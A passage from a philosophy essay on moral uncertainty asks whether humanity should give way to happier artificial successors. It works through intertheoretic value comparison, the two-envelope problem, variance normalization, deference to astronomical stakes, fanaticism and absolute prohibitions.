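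A single life is a poor unit of comparison for someone who thinks that humanity has final value, since that value doesn't grow in proportion to the number of humans. A third view that combines the human-centered and species-neutral views might connect their scales instead. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure matters, achievement matters or both do, but knows exactly how he would weigh them if both did. They don't think it would be irrational for him to use those weights to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does.

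Ben could similarly ask how much well-being he would give up to save humanity if human survival and impartial well-being both mattered. If he would give up at most 25 species-neutral points to gain all 100 human-centered points, then K is 4. This seems a more promising anchor than a human life because the two views don't have to agree about anything, but Ben may not know his own answer. MacAskill and colleagues also describe Beth, who is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered. Someone who felt that way about human survival and well-being couldn't get an exchange rate by this method.

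### The two-envelope problem

The choice of anchor can decide the answer even when each view compares lives precisely. Suppose Ben is evenly divided between a species-neutral view, on which a successor's life is worth 10 human lives because it is so much longer and happier, and a human-centered view, on which it is worth 0.01 human lives. He can take the average using either life as his unit.

| Unit | What he values | Species-neutral view | Human-centered view | Average |
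|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One human life | A successor's life | 10 | 0.01 | 5.005 |
| One successor's life | A human life | 0.1 | 100 | 50.05 |

Ben used the same credences and the same two views on both lines, but on the top line a successor is worth about five humans, and on the bottom line a human is worth about fifty successors.

The problem takes its name from a puzzle about money. You choose one of two envelopes, knowing that one contains twice as much as the other. If yours contains X, the other seems equally likely to contain 2X or half of X. That averages 1.25X, which suggests you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to switch back. The mistake is to let X stand for different sums. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching is equally likely to gain or lose you $10, so on average it gains you nothing.

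Counting in dollars solves the puzzle about money, but Ben has no equivalent of dollars. When he switches his unit from a human life to a successor's life, he divides every species-neutral number by 10 and multiplies every human-centered number by 100, which increases the human-centered view's influence relative to the species-neutral view by a factor of 1,000. He needs to know how much more a human life matters if the human-centered view is true than if the species-neutral view is true, and he can't work that out from the ratios of 10 and 0.01. He should favor successors if the answer is less than about 9 times as much, and humans if it is more.

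Brian Tomasik discusses a version with animals on his website, Reducing Suffering. You can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and you are unsure whether to count individuals equally or in proportion to their neurons. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is then twice as good as helping the human if individuals count equally, and half as good if neurons determine their weight. If you think the two views are equally likely, whichever option you aren't planning to take looks 25% better in expectation.

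Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose you care only about a specific kind of brain activity, and you know how much of it a human has but not how much two elephants have. You can then average the possible amounts for the elephants, because they are all in the same unit. But if you are unsure which of two moral views to hold, you can reverse the result by multiplying either view's numbers by 1,000. Tomasik concludes that the problem has no solution in this case, and prefers to allocate resources as if supporters of the two views had bargained over them.

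Michael St. Jules is more optimistic in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, which argues that people should fix the value of human welfare and measure the welfare of all other beings, including artificial systems, against it. We know how bad pain is from feeling it. If scientists found that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, that wouldn't change how bad a migraine is. We don't know how far other beings have experiences like ours, but St. Jules regards this as mostly a factual question.

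The essay takes its main example from Holden Karnofsky, who compared two ways of dividing money between humans and chickens. If we fix the value of improving a human life, a 10% credence that improving a chicken's life is worth more than 1% of that value gives chickens an expected weight of more than 0.1%. Because chickens are cheap to help, they could receive a great deal of money. If we instead fix the value of improving a chicken's life, and a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens on the human-centered view, a 10% credence in that view has practically the same effect as certainty. St. Jules adds that a chicken is a bad unit because its value may be zero, and we can't express human value as a multiple of zero.

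This solution would help Ana, who doubts that successors could feel anything. She can fix the value of human pleasure and ask how likely successors are to have it. But Ben already knows that successors feel pleasure, and wonders whether being human adds to its value. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* acknowledges that the argument is weaker in cases like this, where views may base value on fundamentally different things. The problem can arise even within a single human life, which involves several kinds of value. Suppose a certain pain is equally likely to matter twice or half as much as a certain frustrated desire. If we fix the value of the pain, the desire looks 25% more important in expectation, but if we fix the value of the desire, the pain does. St. Jules suggests calculating separately with each unit and using another method, such as a moral parliament, to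 settle conflicts between the results.

A successor could also follow St. Jules's advice and fix the value of its own experiences. With Ben's numbers, the human and the successor would each conclude that the other's kind of life is worth more. St. Jules accepts that the approach might produce disagreements that nobody can resolve, but doesn't think these are worse than other moral disagreements. Such a disagreement may be tolerable between two people, but that doesn't help Ben much, because he has both units in mind and no reason to prefer his own if species neutrality is true.

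### Giving each view the same spread

Ben could compare the views using only the pattern of their scores, without looking for something they share. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad, which is called range normalization. Both columns of Ben's table already run from 0 to 100, so K is 1, and sharing comes out best if p is between about 0.01% and 90.9%.

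Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equate the distance between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason for using the range. They propose variance normalization instead, drawing on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. The variance of a set of scores is the average of their squared distances from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To normalize a view, we subtract its mean from each score and divide the result by its standard deviation.

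The human-centered scores of 100, 90 and 0 have a mean of 63.33 and a standard deviation of

√[(36.67² + 26.67² + 63.33²) / 3] = 44.97.

The species-neutral scores of 0, 99.99 and 100 have a mean of 66.66 and a standard deviation of 47.14. The normalized scores are as follows.

| Future | Human-centered | Species-neutral | Average at p = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans only | 0.815 | −1.414 | −0.299 |
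| Shared | 0.593 | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Successors only | −1.408 | 0.707 | −0.351 |

Sharing is clearly the best option at even credence. The exchange rate K is 44.97 divided by 47.14, or about 0.954, so sharing beats successors when p is above about 0.01% and beats humans when p is below about 90.5%. Equating the distance from the best score to the mean instead would raise the upper limit only to 91.7%, so the choice of statistic hardly matters here as long as Ben includes all three futures.

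MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalization because they want equally credible views to have "equal say" when there is no fact about which has more at stake. Their first argument is that a view that scores every option the same would never affect a decision, so we can measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. With a fixed number of equally weighted options, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Their second argument is based on voting power. Before we know how someone divides her credence among the views, a tiny increase in her credence in any one of them should improve her decisions, as measured by that view, by the same expected amount. Only variance normalization meets this condition.

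They also think range normalization gives too much power to views that sort nearly all acts into two groups. Their example is a woman with 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can get. The lower limit is 10 billion people in agony. Range normalization makes a lie as bad as 10 billion people in agony, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute view is only 0.000001%. Normalizing by variance reduces the absolute view's influence because that view puts so many acts at its extremes.

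Unlike the range, variance has the weakness that it depends on how we count options. Suppose Ben divides the successors-only future into one where the successors live on Mars and one where they live in orbit, though neither view cares about the difference. With four options instead of three, K rises from 0.95 to 1.10. MacAskill and colleagues respond by assigning each option a size, so that the sizes of a divided option's parts add up to the size of the original. This solves the problem, but someone still has to choose the original sizes. The figures above give each future a size of one third.

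### Narrow and broad normalization

A more serious question is which options to include. Narrow normalization uses only those available in the current choice, while broad normalization uses a larger set, perhaps every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because nobody could calculate the variance of the values a moral view assigns to every conceivable option.

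When only two options are available, narrow normalization makes the difference between them equally large on every view. If the views disagree, the choice follows the view with more credence. In a choice between humans only and successors only, Ben would therefore choose the same option as he would under My Favorite Theory.

This might seem reasonable when each view ranks a different extreme first, but it seems much worse when the missing option is the humans-only future. Suppose p is 0.4 and all three futures are available, so Ben shares. He then learns that the humans-only future is impossible. He wasn't going to choose it, but he now has to normalize again over the other two. Taking away humanity's small share lowers value by 90 points on the human-centered scale and raises it by a hundredth of a point on the species-neutral scale. Narrow normalization treats these changes as equally large,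 so Ben gives everything to successors.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that, under narrow methods, removing an option a person had already rejected can change her choice. They think broad methods have worse problems, and they doubt the usual arguments for consistency. One such argument is that inconsistency in elections encourages voters to misrepresent their preferences, but moral views aren't agents and can't do that. They also reject the complaint that narrow methods ignore how much is at stake, because incomparable views have no shared measure of stakes.

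That reply doesn't seem to cover Ben's case. He can tell that the last hundredth of a point is trivial on the species-neutral view without comparing the two views, because it is a ten-thousandth of the difference between humans only and successors only on that same view. Narrow normalization discards this information as soon as the humans-only future becomes unavailable. Equal spread gives the views equal influence over that one decision, but only by giving a trivial difference on the species-neutral view as much weight as the survival of humanity has on the human-centered view.

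Broad normalization would keep the information, but it makes the result depend on futures that nobody would choose. Suppose Ben must choose between a humans-only future and a successors-only future, but calculates the variance over the original three futures and one more, in which successors exist alone and suffer terribly. He scores this added future −100 on the species-neutral scale and 0 on the human-centered scale. The extra variance makes each species-neutral point count for less, so he should now choose the humans-only future if p is above about 36%. If he instead adds a future in which humans live alone and are miserable, scored −100 on the human-centered scale and 0 on the species-neutral scale, the cutoff rises to about 62%. For anyone whose p is between those figures, the choice can therefore depend on which futures are included and how much weight each one gets.

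Even with a well-chosen set, equal spread wouldn't measure how much is at stake. If we treat equal spread as a fact about value, then someone who starts to care about animals has to conclude that humans matter less than she thought. In the earlier example with 100 humans and 800 animals, range normalization cuts the humans' value from 100 to 20 on the broader theory. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness. He seems to think that less and less matters, but on an equal-spread account the total at stake stays the same until he thinks nothing has value.

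They therefore recommend using variance only when the views are incomparable. If Ben has good grounds for an exchange rate, such as a settled judgment about how he would weigh human survival against well-being if both mattered, he should use that rate instead of variance.

### A scale outside both views

MacAskill and colleagues think that comparable views share a scale even if they agree about nothing. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. Many people think that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, even though the same objects would still balance each other. That makes sense if mass is a property each object has in itself, not just a relation between objects. If choiceworthiness is likewise a property each act has in itself, two moral views could agree about every proportion and still differ in how much is at stake.

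This is an answer to the skeptics' argument about arbitrary units, at least for people willing to believe in such properties. Letting humanity end would have a definite degree of choiceworthiness if the human-centered view were true, and refusing to create successors would have a definite degree if the species-neutral view were true. K would depend on how these degrees compare. Ben can't look them up, so MacAskill and colleagues say he should divide his credence among more and less amplified versions of each view, using the same intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics.

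The two-envelope problem can return here. Suppose Ben thinks K is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. If he is sure of the human-centered view's position on the universal scale, he should average the value of a species-neutral point, which gives a K of 5.05. If he is sure of the species-neutral view's position, he should average the value of a human-centered point, which gives a K of about 0.2. At p = 0.5, he would choose successors over humans if he used the higher K, and humans over successors if he used the lower one. In both cases he would share if he could. The universal scale guarantees that one of these calculations is wrong, but he can't tell which from the ratio between the views alone.

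Sepielli suggested using blame as a common scale for the two views. Ben would ask how much he would blame someone for letting humanity die out if the human-centered view were true, and how much for refusing to create happier successors if the species-neutral view were true. His actual reactions are a poor guide, since he might be forgiving, or too depressed by one of the views to blame anyone. MacAskill and colleagues think it is better to ask how much blame is fitting, but they can't see how to measure degrees of fitting blame without already knowing how the views compare.

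Jacob Ross proposed that what a person should do under moral uncertainty determines how much is at stake on each view, rather than the other way around. If someone has 10% credence in one view and 90% in its rival, and should still follow the less likely view, then that view must have at least nine times as much at stake. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. Suppose Kate is 20% confident that she has strong duties to the global poor. She should probably give them some of her money, but that seems to be because the duties would be so important if they existed.

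Stefan Riedener accepts Ross's order of explanation and defends constructivism, which holds that comparisons between moral views result from reasonable deliberation about what to do under uncertainty, and that there are no independent facts for that deliberation to discover. Constructivism therefore needs no universal scale. It also means that Ben can't settle a difficult choice by looking up K, because he needs some judgments about what to do before he can have a K.

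We can still use those judgments to correct one another. Suppose Ben decides that if sharing were impossible, he should choose humans only at any p above 0.2, which makes his K 0.25. Suppose he also feels sure that he should share, if he can, when p is 0.8. These judgments conflict, because with a K of 0.25, humans only scores 80 at that credence and sharing scores 77. For sharing to win, K has to be above 0.4, and he would then have to favor successors at any p up to about 0.29 when sharing is impossible. He has to give up one of the two judgments, and constructivism doesn't tell him which.

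## When one view has far more at stake

Ben may not need a precise value for K if he has good reason to think it is enormous. He could then defer to the species-neutral view, which means acting on it because so much is at stake if it is true, even if he thinks it is probably false. The argument for deference has five premises:

1. The species-neutral view adds up the well-being of every mind that might ever exist.
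2. There could be astronomically many artificial minds with good lives.
3. Nothing of comparable size is at stake on the human-centered view.
4. Ben should maximize expected choiceworthiness.
5. His credence in the species-neutral view isn't vanishingly small.

If all five are true, Ben should give everything to successors.

### From astronomical numbers to deference

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many minds there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each computer could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and computers around all the stars could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century, or about 10²⁹ per second.

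Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for people who doubt that computers could host minds. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay in settling it would still lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. These figures depend on technology that nobody has built, but Bostrom's point is only that they are huge. He uses them to compare the loss from delaying space settlement with the risk of never achieving it, and doesn't argue for replacing humans.

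To see what deference would require in the three-futures case, suppose K is one million. This isn't a fanciful figure, since Ben got about 1.07 million when he anchored both views to a life in the small human community. Sharing beats giving everything to successors if 90p is greater than 0.01K(1 − p), which we can rearrange as

p > K / (K + 9,000).

With K at one million, p has to exceed 1,000,000/1,009,000, or about 99.1%, before humans get even 0.01% of resources.

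| K | Sharing beats successors only if p is above | Humans only beats sharing if p is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% | 99.99999% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9991% | 99.99999999% |

Suppose Ben is 99% confident in the human-centered view. Sharing would gain him 90 × 0.99 = 89.1 points on that view but lose him 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 100 points on the species-neutral view, so he gives everything to successors. He lets humanity end so that successors can have the last ten-thousandth of the resources, because of a view he thinks has a 1% chance of being true.

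### Why large populations favor views that add

Species neutrality doesn't require adding up well-being. Someone who cares only about average well-being can treat humans and successors equally without caring how many of them there are. Ben might therefore hope to avoid deferring by putting most of his species-neutral credence in averaging.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show why this may not work. They compare the Total View, on which a world's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, with rivals such as the Average View. In the simplest case, we add one person to an existing population, and her life is worth living but below average.

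Suppose N people have an average well-being of 50, and the new person would have a well-being of 10. According to the Total View, adding her improves the world by 10, regardless of how many people there already are. According to the Average View, the change is

(10 − 50) / (N + 1) = −40 / (N + 1).

In a world of nine people, she lowers the average by 4. In a world of 999,999, she lowers it by 0.00004.

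Now let c be our credence in the Total View, give the rest to the Average View, and let R be the number of points on the total scale that one point of average well-being is worth. Adding her has the higher expected value if 10c is greater than 40R(1 − c)/(N + 1), or

N + 1 > 4R(1 − c) / c.

If our credence in the Total View is only 1% and R is 1,000, we should add her once the population reaches about 396,000. Making R a million times larger makes the required population a million times larger, but some population is always big enough. Greaves and Ord point out that this is the opposite of the common intuition that adding people with below-average lives is better when there are few people than when there are many.

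Greaves and Ord's example about settling space is closer to Ben's situation. The amount at stake on the Total View grows without limit as the number of possible settlements grows. Rival views may oppose settlement because of what people must sacrifice for it, but that sacrifice doesn't grow with the number of settlements. Greaves and Ord suppose that settlers live on 100,000 planets for 200,000 years, and that each planet has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If people on Earth give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to make this happen, the Total View has 100 million times as much at stake as a view that counts only existing people. This calculation assumes that both views put the same value on an existing person's well-being.

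Ben can reason similarly if humanity has a fixed final value. Each additional successor raises the stakes on the species-neutral view but not on the human-centered view, so K grows roughly in proportion to the number of successors. Some number of successors would be enough for him to defer to the Total View, however low his credence in it.

The result requires an exchange rate that doesn't change with the size of the population. Mogensen thinks this is a bigger concession than it looks, because under narrow normalization the rate does change. In the example of adding one person, equal spread requires R to be (N + 1)/4. Substituting this into the inequality cancels N, so we should add her only if our credence in the Total View is above 50%, even in a population of trillions.

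The same thing happens with Ben's three futures. Variance normalization gives a K of about 0.95 whether there could be a billion successors or 10³⁸, because the spacing of the scores stays the same. This protects humanity from deference, but it also makes the number of successors irrelevant.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill object to methods of this kind in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who always gave the best achievable future the same value would have had to cut the weight of each good life on an unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a view on which the number of lives matters should lose influence over decisions about a given number of lives because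 there turns out to be room for more. Baker likewise argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) that normalization avoids domination by high-stakes views only by making the method insensitive to stakes, even though sensitivity to stakes was the main reason for averaging.

### Vast stakes on the human-centered side

Deference also assumes that the human-centered view has much less at stake. Whether it does depends on which human-centered claim Ben finds plausible. If he thinks that each additional human life adds as much value as the last, then by Bostrom's lower estimate he has 10²³ humans to care about. The size of the universe then increases the stakes on both views, and K depends only on how many more lives the successors could have with the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom's energy example gave a K of 119 on these assumptions, whereas the two supercluster estimates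 differ by a factor of 10¹⁵.

Bostrom's higher estimate counts simulated human minds, so that factor may not measure a difference between humans and successors. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, originally derived from scans of *Homo sapiens*, and suggests that these people might be human in some meaningful sense. If they count as human under Ben's human-centered view, the larger number could apply to that view too.

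A view that gives priority to existing people might also have astronomical stakes. Bostrom first assumes that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when the paper appeared. Bostrom considers this terrible loss comparable to those from poverty and disease. The stakes could be far larger if new technology lets some existing people live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to give this a probability below 1%, and even a 1% chance could have enormous expected value for existing people. The expected value might not be enormous, though, because more resources may add very little to a person's well-being once she has plenty.

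Ben can therefore answer the argument for deference by making human-centered value grow in proportion to human resources, but this destroys the case for sharing. If 0.01% of resources secured only 0.01% of human-centered value, the shared future would score 0.01 on that scale instead of 90. Its expected choiceworthiness would be

0.0001 × (humans only) + 0.9999 × (successors only),

which always lies between the values of the two extremes unless they are tied. Ben would have to give everything to one side or the other. Sharing was attractive only because a small human community secured most of what he valued about humanity, which is also why the rest of the universe adds so little on the human-centered view.

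A more promising reply is that humanity has an immense final value that doesn't depend on how many humans there are. Suppose Ben gives 1% of his credence in the human-centered view to a version in which everything about humanity matters a million times more than he had assumed. At p = 0.5, with the original K of one million, sharing now gains about 450,000 points on the human-centered side and loses 5,000 on the other, so he shares.

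Greaves and Ord use "hysterical" for a theory that makes everything a million times more important than the natural version does, and they recommend giving such theories very little credence. Ben needs an independent reason to believe that humanity matters that much. Otherwise, he is only inventing a number large enough to get the answer he wants. The species-neutral view is less open to this objection because its large numbers come from counting minds.

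### If successors suffer

The three-futures case assumes that the successors are happy. Outside the example, Ben can't be sure of this, and a view that counts the happiness of every mind also counts its misery. Mogensen notes that digital minds might make the future extremely good or extremely bad, partly because they would be easy to copy.

Let r be the probability that the successors suffer, and suppose that a future full of suffering successors would be w times as bad as a future full of happy ones would be good. If there are so many successors that the well-being of humans hardly matters by comparison, the successors-only future has negative expected value on the species-neutral view when

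r > 1 / (1 + w).

If suffering and happiness count equally, r has to be above 50%. But MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. The threshold then falls to between 20% and 9%. On a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, w might be 10,000, and a 0.01% probability of suffering would be enough.

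Above the threshold, the species-neutral view recommends giving everything to humans, and a K of one million makes that recommendation just as hard to resist. Sharing would be almost as bad as giving successors everything, since they would still have 99.99% of the resources. So Ben can't tell what deference requires from the size of the stakes alone. He also needs to predict how well the successors would live, and the more of them there could be, the more that prediction matters.

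### Bounded and unbounded value

The numbers also matter less if value is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good a future can be, however many happy minds it contains. If a flourishing civilization in one solar system came close to that limit, filling a supercluster with successors would add little, and K would be much lower.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three versions of utilitarianism that differ only in their limits. They use "common-sense utopia" to mean a society that is like ours without its worst flaws and is confined to our solar system.

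| Version | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bounds | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If we give each view equal credence and assume that a value of 1 represents the same amount of value on each, common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.533. A guarantee of it would be as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

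But the three 1s don't have to represent the same amount of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing the views in pairs, using whatever each pair has in common. The unbounded view and the view bounded only from above both treat each additional bad as no less bad than the last, so it seems natural to make them agree about the worst feasible future. This requires multiplying the unbounded view's scores by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their scores for the best feasible future can both stay at 1.

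On this common scale, the best feasible future has an average value of 3,334 and common-sense utopia about 0.87. A guarantee of common-sense utopia is now only as good as a 0.026% chance of the best feasible future. The unbounded view almost entirely determines this result, even though two thirds of our credence is in views on which common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can get.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of strong conclusions here, but they think that on the most plausible methods of comparison, including variance normalization, the difference between extinction and the best future should be larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Bounded value would therefore protect humanity only if Ben were extremely confident in it. Suppose he gives half his credence to the human-centered view, 49.5% to a bounded species-neutral view on which sharing loses nothing, and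 the remaining 0.5% to an unbounded view with a K of one million. Sharing gains 45 points on the human-centered view and loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 50 points on the unbounded one, so he still gives everything to successors.

It also matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, then anything we do changes the total only slightly. A curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over such a small stretch, so doubling the number of successors would roughly double the value they add.

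Ben could avoid this by limiting only the value of the difference our own civilization makes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can favor an option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value and a better chance of reaching some.

They also mention an argument against giving unbounded views so much influence in our world. If the supporters of an unbounded view didn't know what the universe was like, they would want most of their influence in universes where it is possible to create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. So they might accept very little influence here. But this argument relies on what the supporters of a view would trade for, so it doesn't apply to someone who simply averages over moral views.

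### Fanaticism

Many people would reject deference even if they accepted these calculations. They would say that a view with very low credence shouldn't determine the choice just because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. This is the fanaticism objection to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and colleagues credit Jacob Ross with raising first.

Ross replied that we could either accept the conclusion, however strange it seems, or hold that a rational person would give fanatical theories no credence, or only an infinitesimal amount. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. Having no credence in a theory means being certain that nothing could ever count in its favor, which seems overconfident if, for instance, all our intellectual peers might come to believe it after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion is no better once infinite stakes are possible, because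 for any option we should have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely right and some in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong. Every option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, so the method would never recommend anything.

Greaves and Ord's main reply is that the problem also arises without moral uncertainty. Someone who is certain about ethics still can't rule out an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. Greaves and Ord also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name. If you think there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, you can name a benefit large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Almost everyone thinks you should keep your wallet, but hardly anyone concludes that we should stop comparing probabilities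 and stakes. We insure our homes because a fire would be so costly, even though we think the chance of ever making a claim is well below 1%.

Ben has to decide whether deference is more like buying insurance or handing over the wallet. Greaves and Ord give two reasons for thinking their own cases are more like insurance. The first is that an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or something close to it. That is enough for deference in the three-futures case when K is one million, since a credence of 0.9% in the species-neutral view is sufficient there.

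Their other reason is that acting on the Total View would overturn only rather mild preferences in their cases. It would mean avoiding extinction and settling other planets, and most people already think extinction would be very bad. Ben's case is different because deference would mean ending humanity. Greaves and Ord's defense of high-stakes reasoning therefore supports him on credence but not on how repugnant the recommendation is.

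Baker doubts that moral hedging can borrow a solution from ordinary decision theory. Someone uncertain about the facts might avoid Pascal's Mugging by having preferences with an upper limit, so that no promised benefit could be large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. But Ben can't impose a limit on every moral view he finds credible. If he has any credence in an unbounded view, he has to include it in the average without adding a limit. Baker finds such views hard to rule out, because the importance of one person's well-being doesn't seem to depend on how many other people there are.

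### The price of avoiding fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why nobody has a comfortable solution even when the uncertainty is factual. They imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night.

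Every exchange looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. There are three ways to resolve the paradox, and each has a drawback. On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a vast gain can be better than any sure thing. On a timid theory, you should at some point refuse an exchange because it slightly increases your risk, however much it would increase your reward. The third option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

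Bounded value is the most natural way to be timid, and Beckstead and Thomas think it has strange consequences. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change it so that, when it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. That seems a clear improvement, and so does the next step, which raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such steps, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise we save no one. Someone with a timid theory can hold that this is no better than the original lottery, but they then have to deny either that every step was an improvement or that a series of improvements makes things better.

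Timidity also makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies already contain nearly that much, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth would have only trivial value. Ben would have to investigate those galaxies before he could decide how much successors matter.

Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They imagine our descendants choosing between building a wonderful but finite utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. If our descendants were reckless, they would probably put nearly all their resources into the search, and they would continue despite repeated failures unless they became completely certain that it was hopeless.

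Beckstead and Thomas then show that someone who hedges between moral views may have to be reckless even if the best theory is timid. They assume that each moral view and the person's own preferences rank gambles by expected utility. They also assume that she prefers one option to another whenever every view she finds credible ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. It follows that her utilities are a weighted sum of the utilities on those views, with a positive weight for each. If one view in the sum is unbounded and no other cancels it out, the sum is unbounded too. However small that view's weight, she would then risk everything on a tiny chance of a large enough benefit.

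This argument doesn't depend on an independent way of comparing value across views, so Ben can't avoid it by denying that K has a correct value. If he has any credence in an unbounded species-neutral view, the argument implies that he should give up a guaranteed human future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some large enough number of happy successors. But it doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't establish that 10³⁸ successors is enough.

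Someone might ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it precisely enough, so we might ignore them all. Credences in moral views have the same problem, because Ben could divide species neutrality into thousands of precise versions and ignore each one. A credence of 1% is also too large to ignore on any sensible threshold, and it is enough for deference when K is one million. Other methods avoid this deference by giving up averaging, as My Favorite Theory does, or by limiting a high-stakes view's influence to what bargaining would give it.

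*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational if it leads to paradox or bad results. Ben could then average over his moral views when K is 10 but not when K is one million. He would still need some idea of where averaging stops working. Finding the end of humanity unacceptable isn't enough reason to stop averaging, because the average already includes his credence that humanity matters in its own right, and he may be counting that credence twice.

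## Human-centered views that forbid rather than measure

Someone who thinks it is wrong to take people's land for the benefit of successors may not be able to say how wrong it is. She may think it is simply forbidden, or she may rank keeping the land for humans only above sharing it, and sharing it above giving it only to successors, without thinking it makes sense to ask how large the gaps are. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as giving this kind of ranking, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which gap is bigger.

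My Favorite Theory can handle views that forbid acts rather than measure their value, because applying it only requires knowing what the most likely view permits. Averaging across views requires numbers, and it isn't obvious where they would come from for views like these.

### Absolute prohibitions

Suppose Ben gives 1% of his credence to an absolute prohibition on displacing people, one that no benefit can override, and that the successors-only future would require displacing people. The natural way to include the prohibition in the average is to score breaking it at minus infinity. Since 1% of minus infinity is still minus infinity, Ben must reject the successors-only future however large K is. This is fanaticism again, but now in favor of humans. The averaging method also fails if Ben gives any credence to a view on which refusing to create successors is infinitely wrong, because the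 humans-only and successors-only futures then both average minus infinity, and the method can't choose between them.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that an absolutist only has to claim that the wrong is infinitely more important than the benefit. We could therefore treat displacement as an ordinary wrong and the benefit as infinitesimal. Displacement would then be equally bad on both the prohibition and the species-neutral view, and the two would differ on how much successors' lives matter.

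They find this comparison less natural than the usual one but don't rule it out, so they would divide Ben's credence between two versions of the species-neutral view. On one, any benefit to successors is infinitely small next to the wrong of displacement. On the other, the net benefit is, for example, 100 times as important as the wrong. Ben should then displace people if his credence in the second version is more than a hundredth of his credence in the prohibition. This avoids fanaticism, but it makes the decision depend on his credence in a comparison he has very little basis for judging.

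Another proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives violating the prohibition a large but finite negative score and limits how much good consequences can count on the same view. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, no number of lives saved could justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, though a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10%. This works for someone who is sure of the prohibition. In Ben's case, the limit applies only to the human-centered view, so enough value on the species-neutral view can still outweigh the prohibition. If displacement scores −1,000 on the human-centered view and p is 0.5, the successors-only future beats the humans-only future whenever K is above 11.

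### Thresholds of risk

A defender of prohibitions could reject averaging and forbid an act only if its chance of breaking the prohibition is above some threshold, such as 5%. Some tolerance of risk seems unavoidable, since even driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian.

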